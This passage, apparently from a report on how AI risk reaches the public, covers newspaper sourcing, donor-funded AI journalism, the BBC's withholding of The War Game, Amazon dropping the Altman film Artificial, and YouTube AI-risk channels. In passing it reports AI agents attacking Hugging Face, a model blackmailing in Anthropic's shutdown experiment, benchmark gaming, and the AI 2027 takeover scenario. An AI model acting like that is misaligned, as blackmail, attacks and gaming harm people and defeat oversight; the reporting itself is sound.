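Three-quarters of the 208 articles from 2021–22 quoted someone who worked for a company, and only eight quoted an activist. The table below shows how an article's tone varied with the kinds of people it quoted, using figures from Vicsek and colleagues. An article could quote more than one kind. The remaining articles in each row gave neither side more weight.

| Who the article quoted | Number of articles | Stressed AI's benefits | Stressed its costs |
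|---|---|---|---|
| Current company staff | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Researchers and engineers outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Former company staff | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Activists | 8 | 1 article | 7 articles |

Academics quoted in these articles were nearly as positive as executives. One reason is that many were describing systems they had built, and an academic can be as attached to a project, and as much in need of funding for it, as a company founder. The researchers therefore also sorted the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the product. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% stressed the benefits, compared with 46% of those that also quoted someone without a stake and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

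This doesn't prove that the quotations changed the tone, since a reporter writing about a useful new product will call its maker, and one investigating a scandal will look for a former employee. But a newspaper that relies on company staff for most of its stories will probably publish a lot of optimistic coverage. Vicsek and her co-authors note that Brennen and his colleagues had already found that business people were among the most quoted sources and that articles quoting them were more positive.

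Some of the best-known people who warn about AI are executives at the companies that build it. Their warnings let reporters turn a forecast into news, because a chief executive saying his own product could be catastrophic is news in a way that a professor's warning is not. Relying on executives for these warnings also has some awkward consequences.

An executive's fame affects whose views get through. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-measurement firm Carma evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk had 27%. Dario Amodei, whose company presents itself as the cautious one, had 4%. The figures cover all attention, including lawsuits and product launches, so they don't show how many of each executive's warnings were published. They do suggest that being worried about AI isn't enough to make an executive prominent.

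The industry can also end up supplying both sides of the story. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, some follow-up reports covered which of his rivals agreed with him. This was newsworthy because competitors seldom agree to slow down. But Altman, Musk and Hassabis all have AI models of their own, so readers could learn little from their support about whether Amodei's plan went far enough. Readers who heard only from executives could easily assume that the most cautious executive's proposal was the most cautious one available, although MIRI's proposed ban goes much further.

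Quoting an outsider would help with this, and would also help readers who suspect that the warnings are marketing. But well-informed outsiders are hard to find, because the people who know most about the newest models mostly work for the companies that make them. Former employees know a lot and no longer answer to the company, though some have grievances against it or own shares in it.

### Do reporters repeat company publicity?

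The Reuters Institute's article argues that uncritical news coverage builds up excitement about AI. It cites Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". It also quotes Timnit Gebru's complaint that news organisations promote AI in every boom without checking what they wrote in the last one.

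In Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers read 498 articles on how Danish companies use AI and judged 47% positive and 32% neutral, with about a fifth in neither group. Positive coverage isn't necessarily uncritical, because an accurate article about software that saves a firm's staff time will be positive.

Studies of exaggeration itself give less reason to criticise journalists. Vicsek and her colleagues searched their American articles for grand claims, such as comparisons between AI and the discovery of fire, and found them in only a few. The claims usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry developing the system. Articles more often said that AI had failed to live up to its promises. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examines newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil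 between June 2020 and September 2023, and also describes the coverage as more critical than people had assumed.

Reporters have answered the charge mostly through what they publish. One *Wall Street Journal* headline from 2022 read "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality". A *New York Times* article about IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted as a revolution in computing, called it a lesson in "hype and hubris". Some journalists also contradict their sources directly. In the *Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product still stressed its drawbacks, because the reporter had added their own criticisms. At the *Journal* the figure was 7%. A gap that wide suggests that newsrooms differ on how much a reporter should argue, though the two papers may have been writing about different products.

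This scepticism creates a problem for anyone warning of extinction. The most common criticism of AI, made in 53% of those American articles, was that it didn't work very well. Words such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and articles that used them tended to treat them as part of the hype. A reporter who has learned to ignore an executive's promise that AI will transform civilisation will probably also ignore his fear that it will end it. This habit served readers well with Watson, but it serves them badly if the technology improves faster than the reporter expects, as it did within months of the end of the study.

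### When worried donors pay for reporters

Covering AI properly takes time and expertise, and many newsrooms don't have the money for either. Some donors who worry about AI have offered to pay for this coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, runs the best-known scheme. The centre's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, and lists past hosts including *Time*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. The centre pays the fellows' salaries, and the number of fellows grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

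The centre's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has given between $100,000 and $1 million.

That second donor caused a dispute in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, though not about the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI's complaint was fair, because NBC should have told readers about the funding from the start. But the omission gives no reason to think the story was wrong.

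The Examiner raised a broader objection. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Cillian Crosson, who runs the centre, told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and people at several host newsrooms said that their own editors supervise the fellows. These assurances may all be true, but they don't answer the Examiner's point, because a donor can increase coverage of a subject without influencing what reporters write, by paying for a reporter on that subject while the newsroom is losing reporters on others.

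The donors and the centre have also been fairly open about wanting more than good journalism. Open Philanthropy classified a $575,000 grant for the fellowship as building a community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), told candidates that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

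The fellows' work is reassuring in one respect, because money from people who fear extinction has paid for a good deal of reporting on other problems rather than crowding them out. The Examiner's own list of the fellows' subjects includes chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use, nearly all of which are present harms. Otoibhi reports in *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* that when the centre invited proposals for smaller grants in 2026, it named six subjects, including employment, military use and AI in China, but not extinction.

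Tani thinks the fellows have produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should be cautious about reporters whose salaries come from a group with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, briefly had a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. When Tani asked a leading expert on media ethics for an opinion, the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

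Funding for AI journalism is growing. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center promised to give newsrooms and other AI reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). One of the podcast's hosts is Kevin Roose, the journalist who, in Netflix's film, compared the Hugging Face agents to a cult.

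AI companies also give money to newsrooms. A week earlier, OpenAI had added $10 million to an AI fellowship programme for local news run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI is the only funder of the new round and that half of its contribution is credits for its own products. A participating newsroom could come to depend on the tools of a company it also has to report on.

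## Why a film or report may be dropped, delayed or little seen

A newsroom that takes money from an AI company has a reason to criticize it less, and so does a film studio whose parent company has invested in one. Outsiders rarely find out whether either acted on it. They know much more about *The War Game*, a British film about nuclear attack, because civil servants recorded their opinions of it and the government later made the files public.

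### How the BBC withheld *The War Game*

Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965. The 48-minute film shows, in documentary style, what a nuclear strike would do to people in southern England. On 26 November the BBC announced that it would not broadcast the film because it was "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". The BBC said it had made the decision itself, without outside pressure. *Who banned The War Game?* (Cook, 2017) uses Cabinet Office papers to reconstruct the three months before that announcement.

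The decision rested with Lord Normanbrook, who chaired the BBC's governors, and Sir Hugh Greene, the director-general. They had wanted to shelve the project when it was still a script. Huw Wheldon, a senior BBC manager, persuaded them to let Watkins make the film, on condition that they would decide whether to broadcast it once they had seen it. Normanbrook knew the subject unusually well because, as Cabinet Secretary, he had led Britain's secret planning for nuclear war until 1962.

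In early September Normanbrook told his successor, Sir Burke Trend, that the government should see the film before the BBC made any decision. On 8 September he and Greene had lunch with Herbert Bowden, the minister in charge of a committee on the future of broadcasting. According to a memo from that day, both men assumed that officials would advise against showing the film. Greene offered to announce, if they did, that the BBC had made the decision itself.

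Officials watched the film at the BBC on 24 September. In a secret draft three days later, Trend suggested that they couldn't object to it on grounds of public decency, because it was no worse than many other violent films on television. He considered calling it misleading, because it left out the efforts that world leaders would make to avoid a war and made civil defence look useless. He also considered arguing that it would cause alarm and revive the argument over Britain's nuclear weapons, though he thought this would be embarrassing to defend. The government was also about to cut civil defence to save money, and a frightened public might have demanded that it spend more.

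The prime minister, Harold Wilson, didn't want ministers involved. On 12 October he decided that the government would offer no view, but that officials could tell Normanbrook privately what they thought. They did so on 5 November, and Normanbrook told them that he personally didn't want the film shown. He later told Greene that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it".

No surviving document records who made the final decision, or why. Cook thinks there may have been nothing to write down, because Normanbrook and Greene had expected since September to withhold the film.

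Historians disagree about how to explain the decision. James Chapman, in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* (2006), attributes it to institutional and cultural factors at the BBC and rejects Watkins's view that it was a conspiracy to hide the truth about nuclear war. Mike Wayne replied in the same journal that Chapman was making excuses for a broadcaster too close to the state. Cook argues that Wilson's approach let the government and the BBC both deny colluding, although they had been in contact throughout. Goodwin, in *Low Conspiracy?*, suspects that scholars play down such interventions because they fear sounding like conspiracy theorists.

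Chapman and Cook differ less on the facts than this suggests. Both say that Normanbrook and Greene withheld the film after consulting senior officials, and neither mentions an order from a minister. The BBC's denial of any outside pressure is still hard to accept. Bowden's committee was considering whether one of the BBC's radio services should carry advertising, which the BBC opposed, so Normanbrook and Greene had good reason not to annoy the government. The BBC's other claim, that the film was too horrifying, may have been partly sincere. Greene later said that it had horrified him even more than it had Normanbrook, so this could have been his own reason even if it wasn't Whitehall's.

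*The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture* (Shaw, 2006) sets the ban in the context of the BBC's central role in Cold War propaganda. Greene had run the BBC's broadcasts to Russia and Eastern Europe. The BBC's leaders could also guess what ministers wanted because of a precedent ten years earlier. In 1955 the Churchill government threatened to veto programmes that were too graphic about nuclear weapons, and the BBC dropped a radio programme on the hydrogen bomb and a television appearance by Joseph Rotblat, a scientist who opposed nuclear weapons.

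This was suppression, because documents prove that the BBC withheld the film over its content. But anyone looking only for a government order would have missed it. People at a company could do the same if they knew which films would embarrass a business partner.

### Amazon drops *Artificial*

*Artificial* is a $40 million drama about OpenAI, particularly the few days in November 2023 when its board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, with Andrew Garfield as Altman. Amazon developed and paid for it. According to Key4biz's *"Artificial", il film di Guadagnino sui rischi dell'AI*, Guadagnino got the script from his contacts at Amazon and persuaded the company not to delay production, because the story was so recent. He finished filming in October 2025.

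On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI, and up to $35 billion more under conditions it didn't specify (The Washington Times, 2026). OpenAI would also use more of Amazon's cloud computing. Amazon's film studio, MGM, still planned to release *Artificial* in early 2027, possibly after a premiere at the South by Southwest festival that spring, according to *Netflix, Focus Pull Out of Chase for Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'* (Fuster, 2026).

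In mid-June, less than four months after the investment, the newsletter Puck reported that the studio had dropped the film. Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM, reportedly made the decision. In a statement that Screen Daily printed in full, the studio praised Guadagnino and said that the film would be "better served if it were released by a different studio". It said Amazon was helping the filmmakers find one, but gave no reason for dropping the film.

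Netflix, A24, Warner Bros. and Focus Features saw *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's biopic of Sam Altman, and passed. According to the film blog World of Reel, the distributor Mubi came close to buying it but lowered its bid after hearing that others had passed. Neon, an independent American distributor, was in talks by 30 June (Loving (2026), in *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'*) and acquired the worldwide rights.

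*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October, as Outlook India's *Luca Guadagnino's Artificial, Starring Andrew Garfield, To Premiere* had announced, and had a gala screening in London six days later. Neon scheduled the American release for Christmas Day, according to OKDiario's *Primer adelanto de 'Artificial'*. Bleeding Cool's *Artificial* (2026) describes this as a limited release and dates the wider one to January 2028, a date that Bleeding Cool repeated in October. The year should probably be 2027, because distributors that open a film at Christmas to qualify for awards normally expand it within weeks, and the first Bleeding Cool article also put the 2026 festivals in 2025.

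### What might have changed Amazon's mind

Many people assumed that Amazon was protecting its new partner. *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* (Cheng and Loving, 2026) described the decision in a headline as big tech crossing a line in Hollywood. Someone who had seen the film told Variety that Altman and Elon Musk were the characters audiences would "like the least". Altman had also attended the wedding of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave its investors another reason to avoid bad publicity that summer.

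Others blamed the film. A source familiar with Amazon's thinking told Puck that the finished version was significantly darker than the script or Guadagnino's original pitch, according to World of Reel. Attack of the Fanboy's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman movie 'Artificial' was almost finished* cites a Variety report that the studio had known about the versions of the script long before Guadagnino joined. Both could be true, because a director can make a much darker film than the script suggests. But this explanation is compatible with a conflict of interest, since Amazon could have objected to a darker portrayal of Altman either because audiences wouldn't enjoy it or because Altman himself wouldn't like it.

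Page Six's sources said there was no grand conspiracy and that it came down to a "question of taste", since some people didn't like the film. These sources were also anonymous, and someone at Amazon who did want to please OpenAI would have good reason to tell a reporter the same thing.

Reports of the test screenings conflict. Trade papers said that audiences in Los Angeles had responded warmly. World of Reel, whose writer had published a reaction to the film in April, called the screenings in four cities "a total letdown" but also described the response to a cut of nearly two and a half hours as mixed. Viewers in one city may have liked the film more than those in another, or each set of sources may have passed on the reactions that suited them. Studios seldom publish scores from such screenings, so outsiders can't easily check.

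Amazon had delayed *Artificial* to 2027 before dropping it. According to JoBlo's *Netflix and Focus Features pass on Luca Guadagnino's Artificial*, many people attributed the delay to competition from *The Social Reckoning*, Sony's film about Facebook. A delay for that reason would have been ordinary scheduling, but it still ruled the film out of awards for its original release year, and studios rely heavily on awards to sell serious dramas.

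### *The AI Doc* had a distributor and few cinema-goers

Daniel Roher's documentary was little seen, though nobody withheld it. Focus Features bought the worldwide rights in October 2024, while Roher was still making the film and 15 months before its premiere at Sundance. Many documentary makers arrive at that festival without a distributor, and some leave without one. Focus opened the film in American cinemas in March 2026, to mostly good reviews, and it took about $1.3 million.

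At $10 to $13 a ticket, that comes to between 100,000 and 130,000 cinema visits. Even if all of them were in the United States, that would be at most about one visit for every 2,000 American adults. However persuasive Roher's warning was, very few people heard it in a cinema.

*Won't You Be My Neighbor?*, Focus's 2018 documentary about the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, earned many times this amount, but it was an exceptional hit about a man whom millions of Americans had grown up watching. Most documentaries earn very little in cinemas, and audiences know they can usually watch them at home a few months later.

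*The AI Doc* then went to Peacock, a streaming service with the same parent company as Focus, and by September it was on Netflix in Romania. Box-office figures don't count streaming viewers, who could easily outnumber the people who bought tickets. If 1 in 500 subscribers watched the film on a service with 100 million subscribers, it would reach 200,000 people. Some streaming viewers might never pay to see a film about AI but would try one that costs nothing extra.

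### Four explanations and what they predict

A gatekeeper may turn down or abandon a work because of a conflict of interest, fear of lawsuits or politicians, or an expected financial loss. Or the work may be easy to see, but people may not want to see it. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the films released or offered for sale in 2026.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
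|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Firms with a stake in the company portrayed drop the film, and firms without one compete to buy it | Amazon dropped *Artificial* soon after investing in OpenAI | Several other studios passed |
| Fear of lawsuits or politicians | Gatekeepers avoid dramas about powerful living people but accept documentaries | Focus and Netflix carried documentaries about AI and passed on the drama | Neon, a much smaller company, bought the drama |
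| Poor commercial prospects | Most buyers pass, whatever their business ties, and bids fall | Four studios passed and Mubi lowered its bid | Some reports of warm test screenings |
| Weak audience demand | Few people watch, even when a willing distributor releases the film | *The AI Doc* took $1.3 million | Streaming audiences may be much larger |

Focus and Netflix both turned down *Artificial* but carried other films about the dangers of AI. Focus bought a documentary in which several experts warn of extinction. Netflix also showed that documentary, and made *AI Gone Wild* about the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face. Neither company seems to avoid the subject, and Netflix was willing to publicize OpenAI's worst failure.

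That doesn't rule out a reluctance to offend Altman. He agreed to appear in Roher's film, and *AI Gone Wild* focuses so much on the agents that the head of Hugging Face complained about how little it said about OpenAI's poor safeguards. *Artificial*, by contrast, makes Altman himself unsympathetic. A studio might be happy to warn people about AI but not want to quarrel with the industry's best-known executive.

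Financial risk explains the contrast at least as well. *AI Gone Wild* is 27 minutes long and consists largely of interviews, so Netflix risked little by making it. *Artificial* was a long, dark, $40 million drama, and critics had derided *After the Hunt*, Guadagnino's previous film for Amazon. Any buyer would also have to pay to advertise *Artificial*, so even an executive who admired the film could expect to lose money on it.

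The best evidence that the film had poor commercial prospects is that most studios with no stake in OpenAI weren't eager to buy it. If Amazon had dropped a promising film only because of its investment in OpenAI, those studios should have wanted it at a bargain price. (A24 is a less clear case, because Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's main investors, put money into the studio in 2024.) But the studios did not decide independently. Buyers knew that Amazon had given up on the film, and Mubi lowered its offer because other companies had passed. Even if Amazon had a bad motive, its decision could have made the film look like a failure to later buyers.

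Legal fears are plausible for a drama because a screenwriter invents scenes that the people portrayed may call false, whereas a documentary can show people speaking for themselves. Key4biz reports that researchers helped to make Rich's script as accurate as possible and that much of the dialogue comes from what people really said, which would help against a defamation claim. OpenAI also has a record of using lawyers against its critics, as NBC described in its report on the company's threats to non-profits. But the insiders who spoke about *Artificial* talked about tone and taste, and legal fears would be more likely to stop a small distributor like Neon than a company with Netflix's resources.

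The accounts of Amazon's decision don't involve politicians either. At the BBC, by contrast, political pressure is the best-documented explanation, and commercial prospects were not a factor.

A conflict of interest at Amazon is easy to believe, because the film cost less than 0.3% of the company's initial $15 billion investment in OpenAI. Hopkins wouldn't have needed a call from Altman or Bezos to see that the partnership mattered more, just as Normanbrook didn't need an order from Wilson. But dropping the film did little to protect OpenAI, because Amazon let its makers sell it elsewhere. At most, it spared Amazon from releasing the film itself. The studio also kept the film on its schedule for months after the investment, so the investment alone can't explain the timing.

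Both the conflict of interest and the film's commercial prospects probably mattered. Amazon may have seen *Artificial* as both awkward and commercially weak, when a studio might have tolerated either problem alone. Proof would have to come from inside Amazon. An email about OpenAI's reaction would be strong evidence of a conflict of interest, as would test-screening scores as good as those of other dramas the studio released. Poor scores would support the commercial explanation.

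The low ticket sales of *The AI Doc* are easier to explain, because the film had a willing distributor and good reviews. Weak demand is the most likely reason, though a small advertising budget would have had the same effect. Focus could have distinguished between the two by advertising the film heavily in some cities and hardly at all in others, then comparing ticket sales.

### Owners and licensing deals in the news

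Suppression is harder to detect in news than in film, even though newsrooms have similar conflicts of interest. If a studio loses interest in a finished film, other companies can still watch and buy it, whereas an editor who doesn't want a story can choose never to assign it.

Some owners of news publications have money in AI, but they don't seem to keep warnings about it out of their pages. Marc Benioff, who bought *Time* in 2018, runs Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products. *Time* still published Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, which called for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Bezos bought the *Washington Post* in 2013, and Amazon has since invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The *Post* still joined ABC News in commissioning the October 2026 poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society.

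These examples are evidence only against the crudest interference. A general warning about AI doesn't single out the owner's company, and some AI executives issue such warnings themselves. An owner has more reason to object to an investigation of a particular business. A better test would be to compare how the *Post* reports on companies that Amazon has invested in with how it reports on their competitors.

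Many publishers also license their articles to AI companies, which pay to use them for purposes such as training models or answering users' questions about the news. The Associated Press signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2023, and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed another in 2024. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, then licensed its work to Amazon in 2025. A publisher that is suing an AI company has its own conflict of interest, because stories that make the company look careless might help its case.

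Axios received money from OpenAI in 2025 to open local newsrooms. The following year it ran a story about the warning signs that OpenAI had missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This is a good sign, but it is only one story, and Axios would have looked foolish ignoring an event that every competitor was covering. A financial tie should have the clearest effect on stories that nobody else has, because readers won't notice if a reporter drops one.

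Comparing publishers with and without AI deals can also mislead. Vicsek and her colleagues found that the *Wall Street Journal* was gentler on AI products than the *New York Times*, but the articles they studied date from 2021 and 2022. That was before News Corp's agreement with OpenAI and the *Times*'s lawsuit, so neither explains that difference.

To find out whether a deal changes coverage, researchers would have to follow the same publishers from before they signed until well afterwards, and compare them with publishers that never signed. They would also need to separate stories about the paying company from stories about its rivals. If a publisher became less critical of all of them, its reporters might just have been impressed by better products. A fall in criticism of the paying company alone would be much stronger evidence that the money had an effect.

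AI companies can also complain to an editor, with or without a deal, as OpenAI did to NBC. That dispute ended with only a disclosure, but reporters who expect a complaint about every critical article may start to avoid the subject, and there would be no record of the articles they didn't write.

### When withholding a film makes it famous

Watkins worried that the BBC was quietly shelving *The War Game*, so he told the *Sunday Times* that outsiders had seen it. The paper published the story on 14 November 1965, before the BBC had announced anything. MPs asked questions in the House of Commons. The BBC allowed a limited cinema release in 1966, the film won an Oscar for best documentary feature, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament hired it for public meetings.

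The BBC finally broadcast the film on 31 July 1985. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*, the presenter Ludovic Kennedy estimated at the time that as many as six million people had already seen it. Newman, in *The War Game Review*, notes that its long cinema run made it easier to see than less controversial programmes, which the BBC showed only once. Shaw describes the film as a highly effective recruiting tool for peace groups.

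The ban probably made Watkins's film much better known among people who cared about nuclear weapons while keeping it from people who didn't. In the 1960s a popular BBC programme could reach more than six million people in one evening, including many who had just left the television on. People who saw the film at an art-house cinema or an anti-nuclear meeting had chosen to go, and many of them must have opposed the bomb already.

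*Artificial* has had a similar boost. Amazon's withdrawal put the film in the news months before it had a trailer, and OKDiario predicted that it would be easy to advertise as the film about AI that Amazon hadn't dared to distribute. Altman then drew more coverage by saying that the trailer "looks awful". Neon's Christmas opening is also earlier than Amazon had planned, and Neon has turned unusual films into Oscar winners before, with *Parasite* and *Anora*.

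Neon has no streaming service like Prime Video, where Amazon could have offered the film to subscribers who weren't looking for it. Most ticket buyers at Christmas will be people who follow serious films or already have an opinion about Altman.

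## Independent online media, its funders and its reach

Anyone can post a video about AI risk on YouTube without a distributor, whereas Neon had to persuade cinemas to show *Artificial*. Most of these videos get few viewers, but a handful have had many times more views than *The AI Doc* sold tickets, and most of those viewers came through YouTube's recommendations.

### Who makes the videos

Robert Miles has been explaining AI safety research in videos for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science. Rational Animations turns similar ideas into cartoon fables. One recent video explains how an AI model can do well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. It uses the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from the people around him.

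The YouTube channel Rational Animations had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views by 17 August 2026, according to *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* by OutlierKit, a firm that sells such analyses. About one in six of those views went to one video on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation unrelated to AI risk, so the total overstates how often people watched a warning.

AI in Context, a channel owned by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, has had the best-documented success. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, came out in mid-2025. It retells AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9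 million by December 2025. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that by 10 March 2026 the video had passed 10 million views and the channel's second long video, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had passed 3 million. Chana Messinger works on the channel and Aric Floyd presents it.

Drew Spartz's channel, Species, publishes an 18-minute video about once every four weeks, according to Social Discovery's *Species*. Its videos include "It Begins: An AI Tried to Escape The Lab" and "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover". One Species video reached 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

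John Sherman, a journalist who hosts the podcast *For Humanity*, has made a feature-length documentary for people new to AI risk. It follows him to San Francisco, where he meets people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. He released it himself, so he didn't have to find a distributor, but he also had no distributor to advertise it.

The big general-interest podcasts have an advantage over all these channels because they reach regular listeners who did not choose a programme about AI. Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett, who interview comedians, athletes and business people, have each interviewed Roman Yampolskiy at length. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity. A listener who would never subscribe to Species may hear him out because they like the host. But the next guest will talk about something else, so listeners get little of the repetition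 that helps people remember a warning.

Online views look less impressive beside cinema visits when both are converted into viewing time. By December 2025, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the AI 2027 video on YouTube, or nine to ten minutes per view. *The AI Doc* is 104 minutes long, so its 100,000 to 130,000 cinema visits come to between 170,000 and 225,000 hours. The video had roughly 70 to 90 times as many views as the film had cinema visits, but only six to eight times as many hours. Some of the views were also repeat views. The video still reached a huge audience for its cost of about $160,000, including staff time.

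### How YouTube recommends a video

Google has never published every detail of YouTube's recommendation system, but its engineers described the main stages in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). The software first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each viewer, based mainly on what that person has watched and searched for, and on what people with similar histories watched next. A fan of space documentaries who has never looked for videos about AI risk, for example, can still get one as a candidate if other fans of those documentaries have watched it.

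Another model then ranks the candidates. In the 2016 version, this model estimated how much watch time YouTube could expect from each showing of a video. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 people click on a lecture and watch for ten minutes each, while 10 in 100 click on a sensational clip and watch for three. The lecture earns 50 minutes per 100 showings and the clip earns 30, so the lecture ranks higher. If the lecture had a dull title and only 2 in 100 people clicked, it would earn 20 minutes and rank below the clip, even though the people who clicked liked it just as much.

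People sometimes watch a video to the end and wish they hadn't, so YouTube also tries to predict satisfaction. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues, also at Google, describes a model that predicts clicks, watch time, likes and ratings separately, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers set by hand. YouTube surveys some viewers about what they have watched and uses their answers to estimate how others would respond.

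YouTube's software collects data on how each viewer responds to a video, so a video that does well with its first viewers tends to get more. 80,000 Hours saw signs of this with the AI 2027 video, which it announced in a newsletter to 500,000 people, many of whom must already have been interested in AI risk. The share of people who clicked when YouTube showed them the video then rose over time, which suggests that the software was finding people keener on it than the newsletter's readers. Only 4% of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube.

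### What earns clicks and watch time

A YouTube video can turn a forecast, which has no event to make it newsworthy, into a story with characters and a deadline. 80,000 Hours credits much of the AI 2027 video's success to its plot, a strong opening, cinematic lighting and a likeable presenter. The team works hardest on the thumbnail, the small picture that people see before they click. It makes dozens of versions for each video, most of them after the launch, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. YouTube lets creators show different versions to different viewers and keep the one that does best.

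These methods can't guarantee an audience. People were more likely to click on the MechaHitler video than the AI 2027 one, and they watched a larger share of it on average (35% compared with 29%), but by December 2025 it had less than a third as many views. The YouTuber Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but the team saw no clear effect on views. The topic probably mattered more. A BBC video about AI 2027 also did far better than most BBC videos, so perhaps a story about the end of the world interests more people than one about a chatbot's bad behaviour.

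Long interviews tend to lose viewers. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast *The Inside View*, said that people watched about 40% of one good 12-minute video of his, but an average of 12% of his most-viewed podcasts. A long interview can still get more minutes of viewing per person, since 12% of three hours is more than 20 minutes, but few viewers will hear an argument that starts in the second hour.

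The search for clicks also favours alarming titles. In October 2025 Species published "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". A viewer who saw only that title would probably think somebody had nearly died. The Chinese writer Sleepy criticises the same habit in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. His example is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which *The AI Doc* also used. According to Sleepy, headlines and short videos repeated the highest blackmail rate, 96%, but left out that the researchers had deliberately blocked every legitimate way out and that nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. A creator who put all this in the title would get fewer clicks, so honest creators are at a disadvantage unless YouTube's satisfaction measures penalise misleading ones.

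Videos that tell a story can also leave out the reasoning. Matt Reardon criticized the AI 2027 video for not making an argument, and some commenters called it speculative or alarmist. The team's list of what mattered includes "emotional weight" and signs of credibility, such as citing serious researchers, but not whether viewers could explain afterwards why an AI system might turn on people. YouTube does not measure whether viewers can explain this, so a creator who helped more of them do so would see no change in the statistics unless viewers also clicked or watched more.

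### What a dollar buys

Donors who want to spread warnings about AI need some way to choose between an animator and a podcaster. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed one in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. (GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.) They wanted to know how many "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" each YouTube channel produced for every dollar spent on it. They calculated the minutes like this:

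Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is the quality of the audience, where 1 stands for a random person in the world and higher numbers mean people with more influence or more relevant skills. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average Robert Miles video, which scores 1. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who wants companies to slow down AI development would give a negative score to a video urging them to build AI as fast as possible.

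Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's videos for 31.6 million minutes, at a cost of $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Miles scores 1 for Qf by definition, and if his message also scores the maximum of 1, the result is 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles replied in the comments that his channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time, that his Computerphile videos had roughly another 97 million, and that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. The table shows how much each correction changes the answer if the audience weight stays at 12.

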